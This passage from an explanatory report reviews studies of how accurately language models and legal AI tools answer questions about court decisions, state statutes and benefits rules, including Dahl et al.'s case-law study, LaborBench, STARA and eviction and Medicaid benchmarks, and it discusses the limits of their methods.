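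The score does not measure how often the model would be right without the ordinance. LLRX's review also reports that errors are more common on local law, so a buyer should expect accuracy below the headline figure but cannot calculate the difference.

A vendor that quotes a score should be able to say which jurisdictions the test covered, whether the prompts supplied the law, and whether the questions were public before the model's training ended. LAB also shows that a long document may be right on 96% of points and still need correction, so a supervisor who makes only a few spot checks could easily miss the error.

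A firm that often handles local matters can write its own test, using questions from its own jurisdictions and answers that a lawyer has checked against the current text of the law. The test needs enough questions to rule out a high error rate. A model that is wrong 14% of the time would still answer 20 out of 20 questions correctly about once in twenty attempts. A perfect score on 60 questions would rule out error rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, for questions of that kind.

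## Judging whether a model is likely to know a court decision

Exams and benchmarks mostly leave out obscure law, but researchers have measured how much accuracy on court decisions falls as cases become less prominent. Dahl and colleagues, of Yale and Stanford, published the first systematic study in 2024. The models they tested came out in 2023, so the error rates do not describe today's products. The patterns still matter because nobody appears to have repeated the study on newer models by court or by case prominence. *Commit or Abstain?*, an October 2026 paper on missing legal authority, still cites the 2024 figure for general-purpose models.

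### Fifteen thousand cases and fourteen questions

The researchers drew 5,000 decisions at random from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. They used the U.S. Reports, the Federal Reporter and the Federal Supplement, the printed series that lawyers cite. They balanced the sample by year, and also by circuit for the appeals courts and by state for the district courts. The Supreme Court cases date from 1794 to 2015, and the lower-court cases run to 2019.

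Four models had to answer fourteen questions about these cases from memory: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Most questions were asked in two versions, one plain and one preceded by three worked examples. The experiment used more than 800,000 queries.

Nine of the questions have an answer on record, in databases of case information or in Shepard's, a commercial service that tracks how later cases treat earlier ones. For these, the researchers set each model to give its single most probable answer and compared it with the record:

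error rate = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

Here N is the number of questions, and e is 1 if the model answered wrongly and 0 if it answered correctly or declined to answer.

The other five questions are open-ended, such as what the central holding of a case is, and no database lists the answers. The researchers asked each of these twice, at a setting that lets a model's answers vary, and counted contradictions:

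error rate ≥ (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Here c is 1 if the two answers contradict each other, which means at least one is wrong, and 0 if they do not. For example, a model asked twice for the holding of *Gunther v. Liverpool and London and Globe Insurance Company* answered once that an insurer owes no more than the actual value of a lost ship, and once with a rule about when a foreign insurer may sue in federal court.

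GPT-4 judged which pairs of answers were contradictory. Two of the researchers also judged 100 pairs, and they agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other.

This method misses errors that the model repeats in both answers. It can also overestimate the error rate, because a contradiction shows only that at least one of the two answers is wrong. Contradictions in 60% of pairs guarantee errors in only 30% of the individual answers, so the formula does not give a strict minimum error rate for a single answer.

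A later check by hand suggests that the missed errors matter far more. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used Westlaw to check 300 of the answers about central holdings, one for each case. The contradiction test had passed 115 of them, but only 42 of the 300 were right. The error rate was therefore 86%, in a sample that deliberately favoured answers that had passed the test. This figure combines all four models, so it may overstate the error rate of GPT-4, the best of them.

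### Results by question and level of court

On the questions with an answer on record, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in between. The table gives GPT-4's results in percent. The first nine rows are error rates when the prompt included worked examples. The last five are the share of answer pairs that contradicted each other, from 100 cases at each level.

| Question about the case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
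|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a real case? | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Which court decided it? | 0 | 49 | 83 |
| What is its citation? | 69 | 47 | 27 |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80 | 96 | 92 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45 | 50 | not asked |
| Quote a passage | 85 | 64 | 74 |
| Name a case that it cites | 83 | 96 | 93 |
| In what year did the Court overrule it? | 73 | not asked | not asked |
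| Does it agree with another given case? | 45 | not asked | not asked |
| What are the facts? | 46 | 75 | 71 |
| How did the case reach this court? | 47 | 66 | 73 |
| What happened to it afterwards? | 8 | 45 | 48 |
| What is the core legal question? | 57 | 81 | 76 |
| What is the central holding? | 60 | 83 | 77 |

In general, the models did worse on questions that required knowing what the opinion says. GPT-4 did little better than guessing when asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed, or whether two Supreme Court cases agreed. Each of these questions has two possible answers, so guessing would be wrong about half the time.

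The results on whether a case is real look good partly because every case in that test was real, so a model that always answered yes would score perfectly. When Dahl and colleagues repeated the question with invented cases, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, GPT-3.5 accepted 66% of the fake Supreme Court cases and 97% of the fake district court cases. They conclude that GPT-4 instead tended to deny that any case exists. But in their tests without worked examples, GPT-4 accepted about 80% of the real Supreme Court cases and none of the fake ones. The invented names may have been easy to spot because they sounded modern.

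The quotation results should also be read with caution. GPT-4's errors and refusals account for all of its responses at every level of court, leaving no correct quotations. A random sample of 5,000 Supreme Court cases almost certainly includes some with lines that are widely quoted online, so the software that matched quotations to opinions may have been too strict.

Across all the models and the nine questions with recorded answers, errors were least common for Supreme Court cases and most common for district court cases. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because the prompts usually included the case's citation, which names the printed series the case appears in. Every case in the U.S. Reports comes from the Supreme Court, while the Federal Reporter covers 13 courts and the Federal Supplement covers 94. A model could therefore name the right court for every Supreme Court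 case without knowing anything about the case.

The open-ended questions are a fairer test, and GPT-4 still did best on Supreme Court cases. It contradicted itself about the central holding in 60% of them, compared with 83% of appeals cases and 77% of district court cases. With 100 cases per level, the six-point difference between the two lower levels could easily be chance. GPT-4 also did slightly worse on appeals decisions than on district court decisions when asked who wrote the opinion or what it cites. The evidence for a gap between the Supreme Court and the other federal courts is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a further drop from appeals courts to district courts.

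### When a low error rate hides ignorance

The pattern seems to reverse in the citation row, where GPT-4 gave a wrong citation for 69% of Supreme Court cases but only 27% of district court cases. This is because it declined to answer more often for lower courts. According to the study's appendix, it declined for 18% of Supreme Court cases, 53% of appeals cases and 73% of district court cases. It gave the correct citation for about 14% of Supreme Court cases, 0.5% of appeals cases and 0.1% of district court cases. When it offered a citation for a district court case, it was wrong more than 99% of the time.

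Dahl and colleagues count a refusal as a non-error because a model that declines has not stated anything false. This makes sense for measuring harm, but it means the error rate does not measure what a model knows. They describe refusals as generally rare, which is true for most of their questions but not for those about citations and quotations. On the citation question, counting only correct answers would widen the gap between the Supreme Court and the lower courts.

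### Results by circuit, prominence and year

The researchers compared the models' errors across the courts of appeals, using cases decided after 1981 so that every circuit existed throughout the period. The models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California; the Second, which includes New York; and the First and Third, both in the Northeast. They tended to do worst on circuits in the middle of the country. Most of these results fit the idea that models know influential courts better. The Second Circuit, for example, is a leading court for securities law, and the Third for corporate law.

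A court's standing among lawyers is an unreliable guide to whether a model knows its decisions. Lawyers generally consider the D.C. Circuit the most influential court of appeals, yet the models did worst on it. Dahl and colleagues call this counterintuitive and do not explain it. The results for district courts, grouped by state, are also hard to predict from a court's reputation. Errors were low in New York, as expected, but also in Hawaii and Idaho.

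Case prominence is a better guide. The researchers measured it with PageRank, a score that rises when many cases cite a decision, and rises more if those cases are themselves heavily cited. Among Supreme Court decisions, errors fell as prominence rose. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the decline became much steeper around the 90th percentile, so a decision more prominent than 80% of cases could still fall below that point.

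Among Supreme Court cases, the models erred least often on Warren Court decisions, from 1953 to 1969, and most often on the oldest and newest decisions. The study's introduction is therefore right only up to a point in describing the models as better on newer cases.

Missing training data is unlikely to explain the errors on the newest cases. The sample stopped in 2015, about eight years before the models came out, so there was plenty of time for the opinions to enter the training text. Judges and scholars had probably had less time to discuss them than older cases. The researchers plotted each feature separately, so some of the apparent effect of age may be due to prominence.

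The wording of old opinions makes them harder for models to interpret, whether or not the models remember the cases. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested newer models on identifying which Supreme Court cases overrule others, and all of them did worse on older cases. The paper attributes this to archaic terms, older citation conventions and different styles of argument, and concludes that being able to process longer texts does not solve the problem. Pasting an opinion from 1850 into the prompt may therefore help less than pasting one from 1990.

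When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the models also named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 tended to name Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion, and PaLM 2 tended to name John McLean, who is better known for his dissents. A familiar judge's name in an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

### What the 58% covers

The 58% figure averages GPT-4's errors on nine questions, mostly about a case's catalogue entry or its links to other cases, so it does not measure how often GPT-4 would answer an ordinary legal question wrongly. A lawyer seldom needs a model to name the author of an opinion. A model could also get a volume number wrong and still describe the holding correctly, but that did not happen often in this study. The holdings that Liu and colleagues checked by hand were wrong more often than the catalogue answers.

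The sample also differs from the cases that people usually ask about. Because the researchers balanced it by year, a forgotten decision from 1820 was about as likely to be included as one that judges cite today. Someone who asked GPT-4 only about cases in current use would probably have seen fewer errors.

However, the study covers only published federal decisions. Many rulings never appear in the printed series, and lawyers cite them by their number in a commercial database such as Westlaw or Lexis. Liu and colleagues collected federal appeals briefs from 2012 to 2021 and found that 2,854 of their 27,949 distinct case citations, about a tenth, were absent from CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. Most of the missing citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Models probably know such rulings even less well than the published district court decisions in the sample, but nobody measured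 this.

Dahl and colleagues did not test state courts, which decide most disputes over deposits, divorces and injuries. Based on the results on prominence, a reasonable guess is that a model may know a leading state supreme court decision about as well as a well-cited federal one, and an uncited state appeals decision about as poorly as the average district court case.

### Newer models and less famous cases

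The best evidence on how models have changed since 2023 comes from a Princeton experiment, first published in May 2026. Liu and colleagues tested eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the default for free users, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. They took court filings in which AI had invented citations, worked out 92 prompts that might have produced them, and gave every prompt to each model. One prompt was a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees.

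The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name did not match the reference. For example, a model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, a real reference that belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would contain at least one false citation about 12% of the time at the 1.23% rate and about 49% of the time at the 6.57% rate. Newer models also put more citations in each document, which further raises the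 chance that a document contains a false one.

The cited cases also became less famous. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had themselves been cited more than 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o fell as low as 105. This shift toward obscure cases cannot by itself explain the return of false citations with GPT-5.1, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest hallucination rate. The experiment does not identify what else contributed.

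Comparing the 6.57% with the 58% does not measure progress, because the cases were chosen differently. In the Princeton experiment, the model chose which cases to cite and could stick to those it knew. Dahl and colleagues chose the cases themselves, mostly ones that no model would have cited on its own. A user who asks about a particular case found in an opponent's brief is closer to the second situation, so the 6.57% is too optimistic for that user. The Princeton count also treats a citation as correct if the case exists under that name, even if the model misstates what the court decided.

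In a summary of *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the researchers claim only that free and low-cost models are probably not improving. Paid models may do better, and OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.1.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) suggests that at least some models released after 2023 were still particularly weak on case law. An annotator checked each law and precedent that o3 and other models mentioned in their essays, and found that 66.9% of the mentions of precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the mentions of laws. The errors were most frequent with o3, the model that earned three A+s on Maryland's law school exams.

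### Features of a case to check beforehand

A reader can look up several features of a decision before asking a model about it. The weight given to each one below is a judgement based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested the features as a checklist.

| Feature | How to check it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Date compared with the end of the model's training | The developer's description of the model | Decisive if the decision is later |
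| Number of later cases that cite it | The list of citing cases on CourtListener | High |
| Publication in a printed series | Whether the citation has only a Westlaw or Lexis number | High if it does |
| Level of court | The citation | Moderate, mainly for the Supreme Court against the rest |
| Age | The year | Moderate for very old and recent cases |
| A rule or test named after the case | Any general guide to the subject | Some |
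| Circuit or state | The citation | Low |

Among cases old enough to be in the training text, citation count deserves the most attention, but a low count is stronger evidence that a model doesn't know a case than a high count is that it does. Li tested how well models recognise researchers and found that a high citation count was nearly necessary for recognition but not sufficient. Models responded to how often the specific fact appears in text, which citations measure only roughly. A case may have hundreds of citations and still be poorly known if later judges cite it in long lists without saying what it decided.

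No particular number of citations separates the cases a model is likely to know from those it isn't. GPT-4o's median of 105 shows that a model from 2024 could correctly name many cases with about a hundred citations, but not that it knew most such cases or what they held. A model's memory is a poor source for a case with no citations, or only two or three, whatever court decided it.

The level of the court should count for less than citations, because it is partly a proxy for them. Someone who has looked up the citing cases gains little from also knowing that the decision came from the Supreme Court. The level is most useful when there is no time to look up citations, and even then only as a reason to be more suspicious of a model's answers about lower-court cases.

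A case that gave its name to something, as *Miranda v. Arizona* did to the warnings that police read to suspects, is probably better known than its citation count suggests. Similarly, Li found that two computer scientists with only 267 and 318 citations had recognition rates of 57% and 69%, apparently because people associate them with widely used tools. Li also suggests that unusual names help, so a model may confuse a *United States v. Smith* with another case of the same name. Li studied people, not cases, so these effects should matter only when it is otherwise unclear whether a model knows a case.

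Relying on a model for a recent decision is risky even if the decision falls just inside the training period. Results were weak even for cases that were already eight years old, which suggests that a few months of commentary are not enough. The year matters less for a recent case that made headlines.

The features are also a poor guide to whether a model will get a decision's finer details right. ChatGPT invented a dissent in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, a widely discussed case. For a case like that, a model's summary of the main holding is a sensible starting point, but a quotation, a page number or a minor judge's opinion needs to be checked against the text of the decision.

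## Asking about state statutes and comparing the fifty states

National employers and federal agencies often need to know the rule in every state. A fifty-state survey is a table or report of how each state treats the same legal question, such as whether a worker must repay unemployment benefits that the state paid by mistake. These surveys are also the main source of evidence on how well models know state statutes, because a good one gives the answer to the same question for all fifty states.

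### What a survey involves

The researcher first has to define the question narrowly enough that every state's law gives a clear answer. The researcher then finds the provision in each code, where it may have an unfamiliar name. Kansas puts unemployment insurance in its Employment Security Act, for example, and Florida calls it Reemployment Assistance. The researcher has to read each provision with its definitions, exceptions and cross-references, and repeat the work when legislatures change the law. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) cites an estimate of three months for a thorough survey by hand.

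The U.S. Department of Labor publishes one of the largest surveys of state law, the *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws*. About half a dozen lawyers spend roughly six months on an edition, which has 200 pages and 86 tables.

The two leading paid legal databases now sell AI tools for this work. Westlaw advertises that its tool can search all fifty states at once, and LexisNexis promises surveys "in minutes".

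### Why nearly identical statutes are a trap

States often copy a federal or model statute and then change parts of it. A language model comparing two versions has to identify which differences in wording change the rule.

Hariri and Ho give an example from the definition of an employer. Under federal unemployment tax law, a business can count as an employer if it had at least one worker on 20 days in the year, each in a different calendar week. Colorado's statute has the same test in almost the same words. Google's Gemini wrongly reported a difference, giving Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks.

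A café that hires a helper for 20 days in a row in July meets neither law's test, because those days fall in only three or four calendar weeks. Gemini's answer implies that the café would meet Colorado's test but not the federal one. A café with a helper every Saturday for 20 weeks meets both.

Other states do differ from the federal rule. Alaska's definition covers anyone who employs a worker at any time, and California's covers a business with a payroll over $100. A tool that always answers "same as federal" would miss these states, while one that treats every variation in wording as a legal difference would wrongly include Colorado.

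*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes two more provisions that are easy to misread. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering with retrieval.) Vermont's code still contains a wage requirement that applied only to benefit years beginning between 1988 and 1993, next to the requirement that replaced it. In Utah, a worker whom the state overpaid through its own error still has to return the money but does not have to pay the state's legal costs. Someone skimming that section for the words "administrative error" could easily report that the state forgives the debt.

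### Turning government tables into questions

Hariri and Ho built a benchmark called LaborBench from the 2023 edition of the Labor Department's survey. Each table in the survey has a row for each state and one or more columns for particular rules. The researchers turned each column heading into a question, wrote a version for each state, and used the table entry as the correct answer. For example, the column on withholding state taxes became a question about whether workers in a given state can choose to have state income tax taken out of their benefits. The researchers included the text that introduces the table as context.

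The full set has about 3,700 questions, whose answers may be words, numbers, or yes or no. The researchers tested models only on yes-or-no questions, and they created more of these from 20 further tables. For example, they turned the table of states that define "employer" differently from federal law into a question for every state about whether its definition differs.

To test retrieval, the researchers also needed a searchable copy of the law. Their corpus, StateCodes, contains the statutes of all 50 states (488 million words in 1.8 million sections) and the regulations of 45 states (268 million words in 2.2 million sections). The text comes from Justia, a free legal website, and dates from 2023 to match the survey. For the tests, they narrowed the corpus to unemployment insurance law, so the search was easier than one through a whole state code.

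### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead in a survey. If only five states have a rule, a tool that answers "no" for every state is right 90% of the time and useless. Researchers therefore report two more measures:

- **Precision** is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that are right.
- **Recall** is the share of the true "yes" cases that the tool found.

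If 20 states have a rule and a tool names ten states, eight of them correctly, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When precision and recall are far apart, F1 is close to the lower one, so a tool needs to do well on both to get a high score.

### What retrieval added

Hariri and Ho tested five models from 2024, three of them both with and without retrieval. With retrieval, each model received the five sections that the search software ranked highest. The table gives results in percent for OpenAI's search software, the only one the researchers tried with all five models.

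| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with retrieval | F1 from memory | F1 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.4 | 63.8 | 54.7 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.4 | 69.9 | 17.9 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1 | 65.0 | 56.4 | 68.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | not tested | 69.2 | not tested | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not tested | 60.0 | not tested | 64.7 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy from memory but by far the lowest F1, because it answered "no" to almost everything and so found only 11% of the true "yes" cases.

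Across the models, retrieval raised F1 from 48.1 to 66.5. Recall rose from about 52% to 81%, while precision rose only from 45% to 57%. The models became much better at identifying when a state had a rule, but only a little better at excluding similar provisions that did not count.

Retrieval caused fewer errors than the model's use of the retrieved text. In 30 answers that the researchers checked by hand, the right section was among the five retrieved 93% of the time, but the model cited it only 73% of the time. Even when the citation was right, the answer was wrong about a fifth of the time. With only 30 answers these figures are rough, but they suggest that a model can cite the right section of a state code and still misread it.

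Results also varied by state. With retrieval, F1 ranged from 52 in Virginia to 81 in Arkansas. Without retrieval, models did best on Mississippi and worst on Louisiana. Retrieval added 30 points in Idaho and 5 in California, and it generally helped more in states with fewer people (r = −0.40). Models may have seen less text about small states, but the study does not test that explanation. Each state has only about 30 yes-or-no questions, so its score is a weak guide to how a model will do there on another subject.

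### Westlaw, Lexis and STARA

In 2026, Afane and colleagues tested three legal research tools on the 1,647 yes-or-no questions: the survey tools of Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, and STARA (the Statutory Research Assistant), from a Stanford research group. STARA splits a code into its provisions and attaches to each one the definitions, cross-references and parent sections needed to understand it. A keyword filter then discards provisions that look irrelevant, and a model evaluates the rest.

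The table shows their results in percent, with two comparisons: a tool that always answers "yes", and general models with retrieval.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50 | 50 | 100 | 67 |
| General models with retrieval | 66 | 57 | 81 | 67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 50 | 91 | 64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 | 69 | 29 | 41 |
| STARA | 83 | 76 | 87 | 81 |
| STARA, after correction | 92 | 94 | 89 | 91 |

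Lexis+ AI has a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.29, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.69 × 0.29 / (0.69 + 0.29) = 0.41. Its precision is close to STARA's, but its F1 is half as high because it missed so many states.

Of the two commercial tools, Westlaw AI names too many states and Lexis+ AI too few. One question was whether a state has an alternative base period, which lets workers who earned too little in the set period before their claim to qualify for benefits count more recent wages. The Labor Department lists 38 such states. Westlaw AI named 49 states, including 37 of the 38, and Lexis+ AI named 19, including 15 of the 38.

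#### Why Westlaw AI says yes too often

Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that the other tools received. The full question about farm workers, for example, had more than 1,500 characters and explained what counts as farm labour and which differences from federal law matter. The comparison was therefore not quite equal. One Westlaw prompt in the appendix is about gross misconduct, while the corresponding prompt for the other tools is about drug and alcohol testing. This may be an editing mistake.

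The tool also treated provisions on related subjects as if they answered the question, so the short prompts cannot explain all of its errors. When asked whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI answered "yes" for Alaska, which has no such law. It cited four provisions, including one on deductions for child support and one on recovering food stamps through the food stamp programme itself. The citations were real, so a busy reader might well believe the answer.

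#### Why Lexis+ AI misses states

Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000 characters, enough for the full question, so prompt length was not the cause. Afane and colleagues think the tool sacrifices completeness for speed, though they could not see how either commercial product works.

In a small experiment that supports their view, they put 24 questions to Lexis+ AI twice, once in a survey of all states and once for three states at a time. In the smaller groups, twelve answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Lexis+ AI users could therefore try running surveys three states at a time, although 24 questions are too few to be sure this improves accuracy.

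A lawyer using Westlaw AI would have to read the cited provision for each "yes" and reject about half of those answers. With Lexis+ AI, the errors are mostly in the states the tool leaves out, so the lawyer would have to research nearly all of those states from scratch.

#### Conflicting baselines

The 2026 paper gives the accuracy of ordinary retrieval as 70% in its text but 66% in its table. The 66% is labeled as the best model from the earlier study, yet all four figures listed for that model match the averages Hariri and Ho report across models. Their most accurate combination reached 71.6%, so 70% is closer to the best result.

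The text also gives an F1 of 73 for always answering "yes", while the table gives 67. Both may be too high. Westlaw AI gave 596 wrong "yes" answers at 50% precision, so it must have given about 596 right ones. With a recall of 91%, that means the correct answer was "yes" for about 655 questions, or 40% of the total. The same calculation gives 40% from STARA's figures and about 45% from Lexis+ AI's. At those rates, always answering "yes" would score an F1 of 57 to 62, slightly below Westlaw AI's 64, and always answering "no" would be right 55% to 60% of the time.

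On these figures, Westlaw AI was about as accurate as always answering "no", rather than worse than always answering "yes", as the paper concludes. STARA's lead is large enough that it holds against any of these baselines.

### When the answer key is wrong

STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that conflicted with the Labor Department's tables. Afane and colleagues checked each one against the state code and found that 135 were correct and the department's lawyers had missed the provisions. Of the rest, 44 were reasoning errors, many involving expired rules still printed in the code, and two cited the wrong state. Counting the 135 answers as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

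Many of the omissions concern when a state forgives an overpayment of benefits. For California, the federal tables listed only financial hardship as a ground for forgiveness, but the state's code also allows it when recovery would be unfair to a worker who was not at fault, and when the employer pressured the worker into the overpayment. A worker who relied on the tables could have missed a good reason not to repay. Michigan had the most gaps, with nine among its 31 questions.

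Afane and colleagues suggest that states word the same idea differently, put it in definitions or cross-references, and have codes too long for anyone to read in full. The department has also not published citations for its entries, so they are hard for others to check.

The omissions affect about 8% of the 1,647 answers, so LaborBench's reference answers contain many errors. Some of the general models' "yes" answers that were counted as wrong in the 2025 study were presumably also right, so the models' true precision was probably higher than 57%.

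The 92% figure is probably too favourable to STARA, for several reasons:

- The researchers did a full recheck only of STARA's apparent errors. Where STARA and the department agreed, nobody looked for a shared mistake, so a recheck could hardly lower the score.
- They did the checking themselves, and Daniel Ho, one of the paper's authors, also helped to develop STARA.
- Some of the corrections are matters of judgement. Minnesota counted as having a self-employment assistance programme because it runs a scheme that the researchers consider equivalent.

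The tools rank the same with or without the correction. For a sample of three questions, the researchers also checked the other tools' apparent false positives. Three of eight from Lexis+ AI and five of 47 from Westlaw AI were valid. Even if Westlaw AI had answered "yes" in all 135 of the corrected cases, its accuracy would rise by only about 8 points, to 66%.

STARA's keyword filter sometimes removed provisions with unusual wording. In this test it searched only statutes, so it also missed rules that Utah, Oregon and Nevada have put in regulations or agency policy. It took about 50 minutes to answer one question for all fifty states, which is slower than the commercial tools but much faster than the six months a team of lawyers took.

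### Eviction law

Housing law is closer to the problems that people without a lawyer face. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) includes 6,853 yes-or-no questions based on a database of eviction laws that legally trained researchers compiled for the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. Each question comes with the state statutes that support the answer. The table shows what percentage of the questions two small models from 2024 answered correctly.

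| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 48.2 | 58.8 |
| A rule that another model wrote from memory | 68.5 | 70.2 |
| The best statute that the search software found | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| The correct statute | 78.0 | 75.3 |

Without the statute's text, GPT-4o mini did no better than a coin toss. When given the correct statute, it still got more than a fifth of the questions wrong.

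Part of the difficulty is finding the relevant statute, because a question in everyday words shares little vocabulary with the statute that answers it. Even when limited to the right state's laws, ordinary keyword search put a relevant statute in its first ten results for just 41% of questions. The best method Zheng and colleagues tried did so for 69%.

The second row of the table is surprising because GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose by 20 points even though it received no actual statute. The researchers instead asked GPT-3.5 to write out the applicable rule, or the typical rule in eviction law if it did not know the state's own. This probably helped because eviction laws resemble one another, so the usual rule is often right, though not in states that have departed from it.

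For *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker wrote short cases on damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements whose outcomes differ under the rule that most states follow, a minority rule and an invented rule. The model receives one of the rules and has to apply it. Doyle and Tucker conclude that benchmarks built on common legal materials probably overstate how well models reason about law. A lawyer in a state with a minority rule should therefore check that the model's conclusion follows from that rule, even when the prompt includes the rule.

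### Figures that differ by state

Questions that ask for a number are a harder test than yes-or-no questions, and two 2026 papers by Jiayu Feng of Harvard use them.

*Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Each state has its own limits, expressed as percentages of the federal poverty level. The models answered from memory, with little or no reasoning, for the 50 states and Washington, D.C. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

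| Income limit for | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant women | 59 | 57 |
| Infants | 48 | 68 |
| Parents | 21 | 28 |

Some of the wrong answers were other states' figures. For infants in New Mexico, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit of 405%. Each model was asked 153 questions twice. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current figure both times on 25 of them, and Claude did so on 10. Feng's counts leave out answers that also match an older figure from the state in question, such as Claude's 41% for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Counting every match with another state would raise the totals to 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Claude.

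In *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) extended the test to nine models and found that the stronger models' wrong answers often matched some figure in the right state's records. This was true of 77% of Claude's consistent wrong answers, compared with 19% when Feng shuffled the answers among the states. Several weaker models mostly repeated one figure for many states. A wrong number from a strong model may therefore be out of date, and a user who finds the same number on an old web page could mistake that for confirmation.

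The same paper shows how much the format of a question matters. Seven open models were right between 0% and 25% of the time when they had to give the figure. When asked only whether the limit was above a certain threshold, they were right 56% of the time, which is little better than guessing. Similarly, a model with 60% accuracy on LaborBench's yes-or-no questions may know very little about unemployment law.

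Models do better on tests of benefits advice that let them use tools, but they are still not reliable. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which covers food stamp rules, Claude Opus 5 ranked first in October 2026 with 76.93%. For an earlier version of the test, Vals AI reported that how a model used its tools mattered more than what it already knew, because the rules change often.

### State-law questions that remain untested

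These benchmarks cover unemployment insurance, eviction, Medicaid limits and food stamps, which have unusually good reference answers because a public body or legal aid funder compiled them. There is no comparable evidence for most other state law, such as professional licensing, insurance, probate and family law, so a model could do better or worse there.

Even within unemployment insurance, nobody appears to have published results for the LaborBench questions whose answers are words or numbers. A yes-or-no answer can't show whether a tool gets the deadline, the exceptions or the subsection right, and a lawyer usually needs all three. The tests also do little to measure whether a tool knows how state courts have interpreted a statute, although a court ruling can change what the statute's words mean in practice.

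Researchers have studied regulations less than statutes. StateCodes includes regulations for 45 states, and the 2025 test searched them along with the statutes but did not report separate scores. The test also did not measure whether tools keep up with amendments, because the law and answers it used both date from 2023.

City and county ordinances are the largest gap in testing. The LOCUS corpus, which Peskoff and colleagues released in 2026, makes it possible to test models on these laws. They have used it to study qualities of local codes such as opacity and paternalism. A benchmark would also need questions with answers that someone has checked against each code.

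## Asking about the law of different countries

Researchers can ask the same question about unemployment insurance in all fifty states because the states run it under one federal framework. Countries share no such framework. If a model misstates 30% of a sample of Californian statutes and 40% of a sample of English ones, it may still know both systems equally well. The samples may cover different subjects, or one system may keep in a single code what the other spreads over many acts.

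The form of the questions also affects scores, as it did with the Medicaid income limits. In *LEXam*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions from University of Zurich law exams with different numbers of answer options. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.6% right with four options and 35.6% with 32. Scores on two countries' exams can therefore differ just because the question formats differ.

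*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) uses functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts from a practical problem instead of a statute. For example, a tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit has the same problem in Los Angeles and Sydney, whatever each place calls its tenancy law. A researcher can ask a model how the law solves the problem in each city, check both answers, and compare the error rates.

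### The same problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

Curran and colleagues chose 100 problems from posts on Reddit's legal advice forum, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each as a short scenario with a question and removed words that would reveal the place, such as "DMV", the American vehicle office. In late 2024 they gave every scenario, once for each city, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the models then behind the popular chatbots.

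Each model had to answer the question, give a pinpoint citation to a law and summarise the provision. The researchers asked every question ten times and kept the most frequent answer, which left 900 answers to check. (How often the ten answers agreed was also a useful sign of reliability.)

Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the cited provisions and compared them with the summaries. They called a summary accurate if it was right in all essential respects, a minor hallucination if it was right in most, and a major hallucination otherwise. They used a fourth label when the model's answer was that no written law applied. Both lawyers labelled the same 216 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and researchers usually call anything above 0.6 substantial agreement.

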